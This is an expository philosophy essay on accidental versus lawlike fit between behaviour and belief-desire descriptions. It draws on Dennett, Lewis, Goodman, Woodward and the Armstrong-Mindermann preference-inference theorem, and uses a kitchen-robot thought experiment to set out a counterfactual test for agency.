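# Accidental and non-accidental fit between behaviour and belief-desire descriptions

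## Explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires

People explain what others do by citing their beliefs and desires, which philosophers call belief-desire explanation. For example, a woman crosses the road because she wants coffee and thinks the café on the other side is open. Such explanations work so well for people that hardly anyone notices using them. People also extend them to dogs, chess programs and thermostats, which raises a philosophical problem because behaviour can match a set of beliefs and desires that had no part in producing it. A branch that falls on a burglar's ladder does what a loyal guard would have done, but it has no beliefs or desires.

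Many philosophers call a system an "agent" only if it pursues goals and its representations of its surroundings govern what it does. By that standard the branch is not an agent, even though its fall suits the householder. Explaining exactly what the branch lacks, and what a dog or a robot would need to have it, requires a careful account of what beliefs and desires are supposed to do.

### The two jobs

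Beliefs are supposed to match the world, while desires are supposed to get the world to match them. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge and finds none has made a mistake and should drop the belief. If they merely wanted milk to be there, they have made no mistake and should buy some. Neither state leads to much behaviour without the other. Someone who knows that the corner shop sells milk won't go there for it unless they want some, and someone who wants milk won't go anywhere in particular to get it unless they have some idea of where it is.

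In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) gives an everyday example of how much beliefs and desires can together predict and explain. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone in her kitchen, and a listener hears only her side of the call. Her husband is coming home early, within the hour, and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The listener can now predict that a car will stop on the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The prediction rests on the husband's beliefs that his wife has asked for wine and that a shop on the route sells it, and on his desire for the dinner to go well. The same beliefs and desires later explain why he stopped at the shop. The stop would be puzzling if he didn't believe the shop sold wine, or didn't want to bring some.

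An assignment of beliefs and desires to a system, for the purpose of explaining and predicting what it does, is a belief-desire description.

### When behaviour fits a description

Behaviour fits a belief-desire description when it is what those beliefs and desires would make it reasonable to do. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, makes this exact. The description supplies a probability for each situation the system might be in, and a value for the result of each act in each situation. To score an act, multiply the probability of each situation by the value of the act's result there, and add up the products:

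EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × V(a, s)

Here *a* is the act, *s* ranges over the possible situations, P(s) is the probability the system gives to *s*, and V(a, s) is the value it gives to the result of doing *a* in *s*. The sum is the act's expected utility. This simple formula assumes that the act does not affect which situation is actual. An act fits the description when its expected utility is at least as high as that of every other available act.

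The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the idea with someone planning a long walk who would rather have an umbrella if it rains but not if it is sunny. Suppose this walker thinks rain is 40 per cent likely and values the four possible results as follows.

| | Rain (0.4) | Sun (0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 8 | 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2 |
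| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.0 |

Only taking the umbrella fits. If the walker thought rain only 20 per cent likely, taking it would score 7.6 and leaving it 8.0, so only leaving it would fit. At 25 per cent, the acts tie and both fit. A change of desire can also change which act fits. A walker who hardly minds getting wet, and gives 5 instead of 0 to being caught in the rain without an umbrella, should leave it at home even with rain at 40 per cent, since leaving it now scores 8.0.

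The probabilities are the walker's own and may be badly wrong. Taking an umbrella still fits the description if the day stays dry, or if the walker took it because they misread the forecast.

This definition comes from David Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), which uses different terms. Lewis writes that probabilities and values "rationalise" a piece of behaviour when they rank it at least as high as any alternative. He reserves "fit" for a much stronger condition, that the probabilities and values rationalise what the subject would do after every possible stream of evidence, including streams the subject never receives. One walk with an umbrella is enough to show fit in the weaker sense, but it is very little evidence of fit in Lewis's sense.

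Expected utility theory is an idealisation. It is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, but a companion entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) sets out several challenges to it, including the preferences of people who dislike risk and the difficulty of comparing very different goods. People also don't go around calculating expected utilities, and Lewis never thought they did, as Edward Elliott (2023) stresses in *Radical Misinterpretation*, a defence of Lewis's theory. For Lewis, everyday explanation presumes only that people are roughly rational, with plenty of room for error. So a person who occasionally does something with low expected utility, given the beliefs and desires in the description, can still have those beliefs and desires.

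### Roles, and what fills them

So far, beliefs and desires are only parts of a description. To ask whether a system really has them, philosophers need a way to talk about its internal states.

A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way to certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever knocks it. The functional role of a state is the pattern of its causes and effects, in relation to inputs, behaviour and the system's other states. Lewis gives the example of an intention to raise one's hand, where a state counts as that intention only if it typically causes the hand to go up.

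The realizer of a role is the physical state that plays it in a particular system. Lewis uses the example of heat, whose role is played by molecular motion but might have been played by something else, such as the "caloric fluid" of an abandoned theory. Similarly, the realizer of a belief might be a pattern of connections between neurons in a person and a pattern of charge on a chip in a machine.

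The content of a belief or desire is the condition under which the belief is true or the desire is satisfied. The belief that there is milk in the fridge and the desire that there be milk in the fridge have the same content but different roles. The belief tends to make a person go to the fridge, while the desire tends to make them go to the shop when the fridge is empty.

### Dennett's intentional stance

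In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) begins with prediction to answer the question of which systems have beliefs. He considers someone playing chess against a computer and trying to guess its next move. The player could take the physical stance and use the laws of physics to trace the energy of each keystroke through the circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. The player could take the design stance and follow the program step by step, assuming that nothing has broken down. But even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complicated for their own designers to predict that way. The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which the player works out the best move given the rules, the goal of winning and the information the machine has, and expects the machine to make that move.

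People do the same with animals. A mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict where the mouse will go, without having read any maze experiments, by supposing that it sees both, wants to eat and wants to avoid the cat.

In the method Dennett describes in *True Believers*, the predictor first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent. The predictor then works out which beliefs, and next which desires, it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever furthers those desires in the light of those beliefs. As a rule of thumb, the predictor assumes the system believes all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a hallucination or a lie told by a trusted friend. The basic desires attributed to people are familiar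 ones, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and assumes less as the evidence requires.

Dennett's two papers differ on how much success with this method proves. In 1971 Dennett claimed only that one can explain and predict the machine's moves by ascribing beliefs to it, and that whether one calls them beliefs or "Intentional whatnots" makes no difference to the prediction. By 1981 he held that being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. On this view, to believe a particular thing is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

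This seems to make belief depend on the observer, and Dennett responds to a version of that objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In it, Martians are so good at physics that they can predict every human movement particle by particle, so they don't need the intentional stance. Nozick's question is whether people are still believers as far as the Martians are concerned. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can calculate the exact motion of the fingers on the telephone, but they do not see that countless other motions, by countless other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. In Mrs Gardner's case, a Martian could also predict the arrival of the car and the bottle, but only by calculating details such as how the car brakes at a junction five miles away to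 avoid a collision. The human listener ignores all of that and makes the same prediction. Dennett concludes that anyone can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works on a given system is an objective fact.

Dennett also argues that the criterion constrains a system's internal organisation more than it first appears to. A thermostat hardly has beliefs about heat, since the same mechanism, wired to other parts, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. But it could be given an eye that can spot shivering people, an ear for complaints about the cold, some geography, and the task of buying its own fuel at the best price. Each addition would make its insides more complex and leave fewer other jobs it could do without reorganisation, until its states would be hard to interpret as being about anything but the temperature of that room. The constraint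 is indirect, though. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if the predictions keep coming out right over a wide range of behaviour, whether or not anyone has first found representations inside it.

### Commonsense functionalism

In 1990, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit defended commonsense functionalism, which attributes beliefs and desires on the basis of a system's inner states. On their view, everyday talk about the mind already contains a rough theory of what beliefs and desires do. Seeing a thing tends to produce the belief that it is there. Beliefs combine with desires to produce action, and they change when new evidence comes in. Any system with states that fill these roles has beliefs and desires, whatever the states are made of. We can therefore attribute beliefs and desires to a system without first discovering that its states have a special format, such as sentences written in the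 brain.

Lewis held a closely related view. As Elliott explains it, people know the everyday theory in the way that speakers know grammar. They follow its principles without being able to recite them, but would recognise them if they saw them written down. On this view, beliefs and desires are whatever states make the theory true, or near enough true.

Dennett and the functionalists agree about nearly every ordinary case, because a creature whose states play the everyday roles of beliefs and desires will usually be predictable from the intentional stance. They disagree about what makes it true that the creature has those beliefs and desires. Dennett says it is the pattern in the behaviour, while the functionalists say it is the pattern of causes and effects that runs from the senses through the inner states to the behaviour. They would therefore disagree about a system whose behaviour fitted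 a belief-desire description perfectly but whose inner states had the wrong causal organisation.

### The kitchen robot

The rest of the discussion uses a simple imaginary robot that works in a kitchen and puts whatever lies on the floor into a bin. Suppose a spoon has fallen beside the stove, and the robot rolls over, grips the spoon and drops it in the bin. An obvious belief-desire description is that the robot wants the floor clear and believes there is something on it beside the stove. Given that description, rolling to the stove scores higher than rolling to the window or standing still, so the behaviour fits.

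Someone who adopts the intentional stance can stop there for the moment and see whether the predictions keep working. A functionalist asks whether the robot has a state that objects on the floor typically cause, that differs with where the object lies, and that combines with some more permanent state to steer the wheels and the gripper. Pettit makes a similar demand of a robot that sets fallen bottles upright. It must in some sense register the particulars of each scenario, because it has to cope with bottles of different sizes and shapes, at different distances and in different directions. Pettit develops his criteria for agency from this demand.

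Three questions about the kitchen robot are easy to confuse. One is whether what it actually did fits the description, and anyone who watched it pick up the spoon can answer that.

Another question is whether the robot's behaviour would still fit the description if things were different. If the spoon had landed a metre to the left, or somebody had moved the bin to the door, would the robot have gone there instead? A single run cannot settle this, because a machine that replays a recorded sequence of movements will also pick up the spoon if the spoon happens to be in the right place.

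The remaining question is whether the states that produce the behaviour are beliefs and desires with the contents that the description gives them. A robot could adjust to every change in the kitchen without settling this. Its inner states might respond to dark patches in the camera image, and on a pale floor every fallen object makes a dark patch. The robot might then want a clear floor or an image without dark patches, and in that kitchen either desire would lead to the same movements. Lewis shows that the difficulty is general. Given any sensible assignment of probabilities and values to possible worlds, we can swap them among worlds that are alike in all the evidence the subject receives and in everything the subject does. The swap changes no predictions about behaviour, but it can produce a perverse assignment on which the subject hopes that everything out of sight is horrible. So even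 fit in Lewis's strong sense, across all possible evidence, does not settle content. Lewis therefore adds a presumption in favour of attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the subject's life. Other philosophers appeal to causes or history to determine what a state is about.

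## Accidental fit and lawlike regularity

An interpreter who is free to choose any beliefs and desires can find a description that fits any behaviour, so finding a sensible description that fits the kitchen robot's behaviour proves very little.

### Descriptions made to order

Suppose the robot knocks over a chair, spins round twice and stops under the table. For each step, the interpreter gives the value 1 to every result of the act that the robot performed, and 0 to every result of every other act. The probabilities of the possible situations add up to 1, whatever they are, so the expected utilities come out like this:

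EU(the act performed) = Σₛ P(s) × 1 = 1

EU(any other act) = Σₛ P(s) × 0 = 0

At every step the robot did what scored highest, so its behaviour fits the description that it wanted to do exactly what it did. The same method works for a stone rolling down a hill or a person having a seizure, whatever beliefs the description includes.

An interpreter can also hold the desires fixed and adjust the beliefs. If the robot drives away from the spoon, perhaps it still wants a clear floor but thinks the spoon is in the opposite corner. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) describes a strained case of this, in which someone insists that a woman didn't believe her gun was loaded, because she took the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates. He treats the need for such stories as a sign that the interpretation is wrong.

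*True Believers* contains an even simpler case. Dennett supposes that the lectern in the lecture room is fully rational, believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world, and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern with those attitudes would stay put, as the actual lectern does. If this fit were enough to make the lectern a believer, everything would be a believer.

Dennett disqualifies the lectern because the description gives us no predictive power we lacked before. We already knew the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to match. This explains well how we went wrong about the lectern, but it concerns how we arrived at the description. Other philosophers have looked for something wrong with the beliefs and desires we attributed to it.

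### Charity and what it leaves open

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what would have happened in other circumstances, and who has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. The interpreter only dramatises Lewis's question, which is how the physical facts determine the mental ones, whether or not anybody could find them out.

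Lewis's principle of Rationalization requires Karl's behaviour to fit the beliefs and desires the interpreter gives him. Every made-to-order description meets that requirement perfectly. His principle of Charity excludes these descriptions because it requires the interpreter to represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire. Lewis quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson, who looks for a theory on which the other person is "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", all in the interpreter's own view.

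A crude version of Charity would give Karl the interpreter's own beliefs, including ones that Karl had no chance to acquire. Lewis's improved version allows for the difference in their lives. It requires a common method of learning from evidence that would lead the interpreter and Karl from their own evidence to roughly the beliefs each of them has. It also requires a common set of basic values that yields roughly the desires of each, given their beliefs. The word "roughly" leaves room for the effects of upbringing. Karl may have learned to like raw eel, for example. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, notes a related distinction between a principle of charity, which maximises the truth of the other person's beliefs, and a principle of humanity, which maximises their intelligibility. Lewis's improved version is closer to humanity, and he later used that name for his own constraints.

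Elliott collects Lewis's examples of basic desires that these later constraints exclude. One is a desire for a saucer of mud. Another is a desire to live a long time unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. The constraints also exclude a basic desire to make one exact sequence of twitches. The lectern's supposed desire is intelligible enough, but its supposed belief is excluded because it has no senses and hence no evidence about where it stands.

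Lewis accepted that the constraints would leave some questions open. Sometimes no interpretation satisfies every constraint and several compromises do equally well, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes or desires. He wrote that anyone who proved the known constraints allowed this would have proved that some constraints were still missing. He called this a "credo", and it is more a statement of faith than an argument.

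Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, show how much a person's choices alone leave open. They use Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which both Lewis and Davidson admired. In this theory, a person called Karla gives a probability and a utility to every proposition she considers, with a utility of 0 for a proposition that is certain to be true. Even if Karla's preferences obey all the theory's axioms, they fix only the product of each proposition's probability and utility. Here are two assignments, with made-up numbers, for two propositions: that it will snow in London and Karla will have a successful career, and that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career.

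| | Probability | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, first assignment | 0.20 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Copenhagen, first assignment | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| London, second assignment | 0.40 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Copenhagen, second assignment | 0.375 | 1.33 | 0.5 |

The second assignment comes from the first by a rule that applies to every proposition X:

P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + V(X)/4)

V′(X) = V(X) ÷ (1 + V(X)/4)

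As long as nothing Karla considers has a utility of −4 or lower, the new utilities rank all propositions in the same order as the old ones, so her preferences are the same under both assignments. But she considers the Copenhagen proposition more likely under the first assignment and the London proposition more likely under the second. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think there may well be a fact about which proposition she believes more strongly. If there is, no choice she is disposed to make will reveal it.

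This is a serious problem for anyone who wants choices alone to determine beliefs. It is less serious for Lewis, who could also appeal to Charity, and Elliott argues that it is a myth that Lewis's theory rested on mathematical results about preferences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that an interpreter cannot begin with Charity alone, because applying it requires already knowing what Karla's evidence supports.

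### One policy, many goals

A theorem from computer science shows that the problem gets worse once an interpreter allows for irrationality. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. People make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to work out their goals and their mistakes at the same time.

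A policy, π, pairs each situation with the act a person performs in it. A reward function, R, represents the person's goals by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each act in each situation. A planner, p, turns any reward function into a policy, and represents all the person's skill and bias in pursuing goals. A planner and a reward function together account for the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

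Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Their one-line proof uses a planner that outputs the policy whatever the reward. So behaviour alone excludes no goals. More observation would not help, because the theorem holds even with complete knowledge of the policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up.

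Preferring the simplest account does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and they find that some absurd pairs are among the simplest. One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. Another, which is the made-to-order description again, combines a planner that always takes the act with the highest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Both can be built from the policy with a few lines of code, and no pair can be much simpler than the policy, since running the planner on the reward function produces the policy.

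A realistic account of a person is probably longer. It would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what the person will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim without proving it, but they do prove that simplicity cannot separate a set of goals from its exact opposite. If a planner p and rewards R account for someone's behaviour, so do the reversed planner and the reversed rewards, and the reversed pair is almost exactly as simple. For example, a person described as wanting to be healthy and being fairly good at it could also be described as wanting to be ill and getting nearly everything backwards.

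These results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since somebody could invent a language in which the realistic account is a single character. A planner that ignores rewards also arguably does not pursue goals, because its behaviour would be the same whatever the goals were. This is a fair objection to the one-line proof, but it does not apply to the reversed pair, since a reversed planner responds to changes in the rewards as readily as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that interpreters need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that people must already share such assumptions, since they often agree about one another. Lewis wanted Charity to provide very similar assumptions.

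### Ten lucky choices

The problem so far has been that too many descriptions fit. A different problem is that a sensible description can by luck fit a system that has no beliefs or desires.

A machine could look just like the kitchen robot but steer by tossing a coin inside its casing. On its way to the spoon, it might reach ten places where it can go left or right around the furniture and only one way leads to the spoon. The probability that the coin picks the correct way all ten times is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If that happened, someone watching would naturally say that the machine wants the spoon in the bin and knows where the spoon is, and all ten turns would fit that description. But the probability that the machine goes the correct way at an eleventh turn would still be one half.

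The observer isn't being foolish. Ten right turns really are evidence that the machine is an agent, and we can calculate how strong the evidence is. Suppose that one such machine in 1,000 steers by its camera and always turns the right way, while the other 999 toss coins. After ten right turns, the probability that this machine uses its camera is

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999/1,024) ≈ 0.51

The observer should therefore give the next right turn a probability of about 0.75, halfway between certainty and even odds. After ten more right turns, the probability that the machine uses its camera would rise to about 0.999.

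If the observer opens the casing and finds the coin, the probability that the machine uses its camera drops to zero and the odds that its next turn will be right return to even, though its record has not changed. If the ten right turns had made the machine an agent, finding the coin could not have shown that it wasn't one, so the turns were only evidence of agency.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how the machine was selected. If a showman starts 1,024 coin-tossing machines and throws away each one when it takes a wrong turn, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will get all ten turns right, so an audience that sees only that machine has no reason to be impressed.

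Some views of the mind seem to deny that something can give evidence of agency without being an agent. Byrne finds in Dennett and Davidson the idea, which he calls interpretivism, that a person believes exactly what an ideal interpreter would judge them to believe. An interpreter who saw only the ten turns would get the coin-tossing machine wrong, but ten turns are not enough on either version of the view. Byrne's version gives the interpreter every non-mental fact that ordinary people would treat as relevant, which surely includes the coin. Dennett and Davidson think the interpreter has no need to look inside anyone's head, so they would have to rely on what the machine does, or would do, at further turns.

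### Coins in a pocket

The philosopher Nelson Goodman drew the distinction that the coin-tossing machine illustrates. In *The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals* (1947), he supposes that his right pocket held only silver coins on VE Day. It is then true that everything in his pocket that day was silver, but nobody would conclude that a copper penny would have been silver if it had been in his pocket. By contrast, we do conclude from what we know about butter that a piece still in the fridge would have melted if someone had heated it to 150 degrees Fahrenheit.

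In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman adds that finding one piece of copper to conduct electricity is a reason to think that other pieces do, but finding one man in a room to be a third son is no reason to think that the other men are. A lawlike regularity supports claims about cases that never occurred, whereas an accidental generalisation merely happens to be true.

Philosophers often illustrate the difference between accidental and lawlike regularities with two similarly worded sentences, both presumably true: "No sphere of gold is more than a mile across" and "No sphere of uranium-235 is more than a mile across." A gold sphere that large could exist, but nobody has put that much gold together. A uranium-235 sphere that large is impossible in practice because it would undergo a runaway chain reaction long before anyone finished building it.

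There are three well-known accounts of what distinguishes laws from accidental regularities. Lewis compares all the true systems of statements about the world. Simpler systems tend to leave more out, and the laws, on his account, are the regularities in the system that best balances simplicity and information. That system already includes the physics that rules out the uranium sphere, but adding the fact about gold would complicate it and provide almost no new information. It will also treat coin tosses as having even odds, since an exception for one machine's ten turns would not be worth the complication. One odd consequence is that a long enough lucky run might make the exception worth including, and what began as a coincidence would then count as a law.

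The Australian philosopher David Armstrong (not the Armstrong of the planner theorem) thought that laws had to be more than good summaries. In *What Is a Law of Nature?* (1983), he argues that a law is a relation between properties, where having one necessitates having the other, and that this relation explains why the regularity holds. On this account, even an endless run of right turns could be an accident if nothing connected the spoon's position to the direction of the turn. Lewis objected that calling the relation "necessitation" doesn't show how it could make anything happen.

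James Woodward's account, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), is the easiest to apply to a machine. For Woodward, a generalisation explains something if it would continue to hold under interventions, which change one factor without affecting the outcome by any other route. Barometer readings predict storms, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. To test the coin-tossing machine, we would move the spoon to the other side of the room and see whether the turns change to match. Because a coin determines the turns, they would match only half the time. Woodward's generalisations can have exceptions and hold over a limited range of changes, so his account applies to psychology whether or not psychology has strict laws.

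All three accounts classify the ten lucky turns as accidental. An argument that relies on the distinction therefore doesn't have to choose between them.

### The argument against accidental fit

The main argument has two premises.

1. If a system is an agent with certain beliefs and desires, those beliefs and desires explain what it does and support predictions about cases that never arise.
2. If a system's behaviour fits a description only by accident, the beliefs and desires in that description neither explain what it does nor support such predictions.
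3. Therefore, accidental fit with a description does not make a system an agent with those beliefs and desires.

The conclusion allows an agent's behaviour to fit some descriptions by accident. A hiker who tosses a coin at every fork and happens to reach the village is still an agent, because she wants to get there and decided to let the coin choose. Her turns also fit the description that she knew the way, but that fit is accidental and does not mean that she knew it.

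Premise 1 can be true even if people are hard to predict, because it requires only that beliefs and desires make some acts more likely than others, and they plainly do. Dennett estimates that someone using the intentional stance can usually rule out ninety per cent of the legal moves in a chess game, though the player's actual move may still be surprising.

Someone could also deny that beliefs and desires explain anything and treat them only as tools for prediction, as Dennett nearly did in 1971. Others doubt that facts about cases that never arise bear on what a system is. Each objection removes only half of the premise, and the other half is enough for the conclusion because accidental fit provides neither explanation nor prediction.

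Premise 2 is easiest to defend for the coin-tossing machine. The machine went left at the first turn because the coin fell heads, and each of the other nine turns has a similar explanation. None of these explanations involves the spoon. It is a coincidence that all ten turns led towards the spoon, because nothing further explains why they did.

The example works even if the laws of physics fix how the coin will land. Dennett's Martians could then calculate the eleventh turn, so the odds would not be even for them, but they would calculate it from the way the coin spins. The supposed belief about the spoon would still be no use to them, and premise 2 is only about whether the beliefs and desires in the description help explain or predict the behaviour.

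The lectern is a harder case because its behaviour isn't a matter of luck. It will stay where it is tomorrow, and it would have stayed there if the lecture had been on another subject. These predictions are reliable, but they come from friction and weight. If a porter drags the lectern into the corridor, it won't move back, even though it supposedly wants to be at the centre of the civilised world. An interpreter could say that it only wanted to be wherever it was, but then the description no longer predicts where it will be. So a regularity in behaviour can be lawlike even when the belief-desire description doesn't help to predict it. Premise 2 applies to the lectern only if "accidental" covers descriptions that fit behaviour without helping to predict it, as well as those that fit by luck.

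Fit can also be reliable in one setting but accidental across a wider range of settings. In a kitchen where the spoon is always to the left, a machine that always turns left will keep turning the correct way until somebody rearranges the furniture. Whether we call its fit accidental depends on which changes we count as relevant, so the argument needs some account of which ones are.

A system can come to exist by chance and still behave regularly. In the "Swampman" thought experiment, lightning happens to create a duplicate of a person out of a swamp. The duplicate could respond to its surroundings as regularly as anyone else.

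### Real patterns

Dennett challenges the argument in *Real Patterns*. He holds that reliable prediction is all there is to having beliefs. If so, it is a mistake to require anything more for a predictive pattern to be genuine.

Dennett begins with six pictures made of 900 dots each. A computer program printed the same pattern in all of them, ten black dots followed by ten white dots along each row, forming bars, and then added different amounts of random noise. One picture is almost perfect, and another is so noisy that nobody could see the bars. We could send someone a picture by listing all 900 dots, but for the cleaner pictures it is shorter to describe the bars and then list the exceptions. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is more efficient than the complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. In the messiest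 picture, the list of exceptions is so long that describing the bars saves nothing.

The intentional stance saves an enormous amount of work by this measure. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer in the grid out of roughly ten trillion cells. We could predict what it does by applying the rule to every cell over and over, or we could look for the best chess move and accept that we'll occasionally be wrong.

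Listing a thousand left and right turns takes a thousand bits, one for each. If a coin-tossing machine happened to take a thousand right turns in a row, anyone who knew the layout of the kitchen could describe the record far more briefly as "always towards the spoon". So if the record is all the data there is, the lucky run contains a real pattern by this criterion. But another of Dennett's tests is whether people can get rich by betting on the pattern, and anyone who bet at even odds on the machine's next turn would break even on average.

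These tests usually give the same result, and Dennett moves freely between them, but they give different results for a lucky run. His description of the pictures suggests that he would then choose the betting test. He calls each picture a window on an indefinitely larger world of further data, so a lucky run is presumably a small window that happens to look orderly. In that case Dennett can accept premise 2, and his view does not support the idea that accidental fit is enough for agency. He also uses the betting test to reject astrology, remarking that people have got rich by selling the elaborate patterns its followers see in human affairs, but never by betting on them.

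Prediction alone still seems too weak because of cases like the barometer. Someone can bet successfully on storms by watching the needle, but the needle does not cause the storms. Dennett denies that his patterns lack causal power in this way. His example is a restaurant window with a sign in English offering a free lunch. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what it means to passers-by will make more difference than changing its colour. Dennett concludes that whoever finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power, which experimenters can test by varying one thing at a time. Given the barometer case, this conclusion follows only if the predictions also hold up in those experiments, and then Dennett's requirement is almost the same as Woodward's.

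Dennett does reject any demand for a matching pattern inside the head. He produces a second set of striped pictures by a completely different process, which scatters dots around five positions and then sharpens the edges by repeatedly giving small groups of dots the colour of the majority. This process never starts from clean stripes, but describing the pictures as stripes is just as useful. *True Believers* makes the same point about people, in a passage that the online essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes at length. It separates the claim that there is a real pattern in people's behaviour from the claim that a similar pattern in their brains produces it. Dennett thinks the evidence for the first claim is overwhelming and that someone can accept it while doubting the second.

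Dennett also accepts that two interpreters might describe the same woman, Ella, in ways that are both reliable over the years but disagree about particular acts, even about whether she will take her own life. Each interpreter treats their own failed predictions as noise, and Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. The theorem about planners makes this view hard to dismiss. All the pairs in it yield exactly the same policy, so an interpreter could not choose between them even by predicting behaviour perfectly. An interpreter who claims that one pair gives the person's real goals must appeal to something else, such as what it is reasonable to want or what happens inside the person.

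## The counterfactual test for agency

A machine that chooses its turns by tossing a coin and a robot with a working camera can make the same ten turns on the way to the same spoon. But if the spoon had fallen somewhere else, the robot would have gone there, while the machine would have reached it only if the coin tosses had come out differently. This suggests testing for agency by looking at what a system would do in other circumstances as well as what it does.

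### Stating the test

A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened had something been different. To apply the counterfactual test, an interpreter chooses a belief-desire description and a range of variations, each of which changes the system's surroundings, its beliefs or its desires. The system passes if the following counterfactual is true for every variation *v* in the range:

If *v* had happened, the system would have done an act *a* with EUᵥ(a) ≥ EUᵥ(b) for every other available act *b*.

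Here EUᵥ is the expected utility calculated from the probabilities and values that the description assigns under *v*. In other words, the system would still have done something reasonable, given the beliefs and desires it would then have had.

The interpreter has to settle in advance how the system's beliefs would respond to new evidence, or they could explain away any failure by adjusting the beliefs afterwards. If they do this, failing the test counts against a description, but passing it doesn't make that description the only right one, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners shows.

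### What would have happened

According to Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973), "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some possible situation with both A and C is more similar to the actual situation than any with A but not C. One of Lewis's examples is "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over." Tailless kangaroos could stay upright on crutches, but that situation would differ much more from the actual one, so it doesn't make the statement false.

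Lewis made the loose idea of overall similarity more precise in a 1979 paper. For ordinary cases, his method is roughly to keep the past as it was until shortly before the change, allow whatever small departure from the laws of nature the change requires, and then let events follow the laws as usual.

To work out what the kitchen robot would have done if the spoon had landed a metre to the left, we keep the robot's program, battery and lens as they were, let the spoon slip off the counter at a slightly different angle, and consider what happens next. We leave out situations in which the battery is also flat, because they are less similar to what happened. The robot would have stood still in those situations, but it can still be true that it would have gone to the spoon if nothing but the spoon's position had changed.

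The coin-tossing machine fails under the same change. If the spoon's position has no effect on the coin, the coin could have fallen exactly as it did, in which case the machine would have rolled to the old spot. Even if the coin's fall is pure chance, some situations in which the machine takes a wrong turn are at least as similar to the actual one as any in which every turn is right. So on Lewis's account it is false that the machine would have reached the spoon.

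### Three changes in the kitchen

Moving the spoon changes the robot's surroundings and should also change its belief about where the spoon is. To separate the two, we can leave the spoon in place and use a mirror to make it appear elsewhere to the camera. We can also keep the belief fixed and change what the robot wants.

| Change | What stays the same | Predicted response | Disqualifying response |
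|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings: the spoon lands a metre to the left | The desire for a clear floor | It drives a metre to the left and bins the spoon | It drives to the original spot |
| Belief: a mirror makes the spoon appear a metre to the left | The desire for a clear floor, and the spoon's real position | It drives to the empty spot and closes its gripper on nothing | It drives straight to the real spoon |
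| Desire: the owner resets the robot to want fallen cutlery in the sink | The belief about where the spoon is | It fetches the spoon and takes it to the sink | It drops the spoon in the bin |

The mirror matters because a machine can pass the first test without using its camera. If a magnet in its nose pulled it towards steel, it would follow the spoon anywhere in the kitchen, and the mirror would make no difference. That result would refute the description that says the machine believes what its camera shows. An interpreter could then propose that the machine gets its beliefs from the magnet, and test this proposal by hiding a second magnet under the floor.

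People pass versions of all three tests every day, but we can rarely change one of a person's beliefs without changing anything else. Someone who learns that the soup in the fridge is gone may also conclude that their flatmate is home, and that belief could affect what they do next. The interpreter's prediction has to include these further effects.

The test also requires behaviour to stay the same when a change is too small to affect which action is best. Suppose the robot has time for one trip, and thinks the spoon is 70 per cent likely to be beside the stove and 30 per cent likely to be beside the window. If picking it up is worth 10 in either place, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7 for going to the stove and 3 for going to the window. If the stove's probability falls to 60 per cent, the expected values become 6 and 4, so the robot should still go to the stove, and setting off for the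 window would count against the description. If it falls to 40 per cent, they become 4 and 6, and the robot should go to the window.

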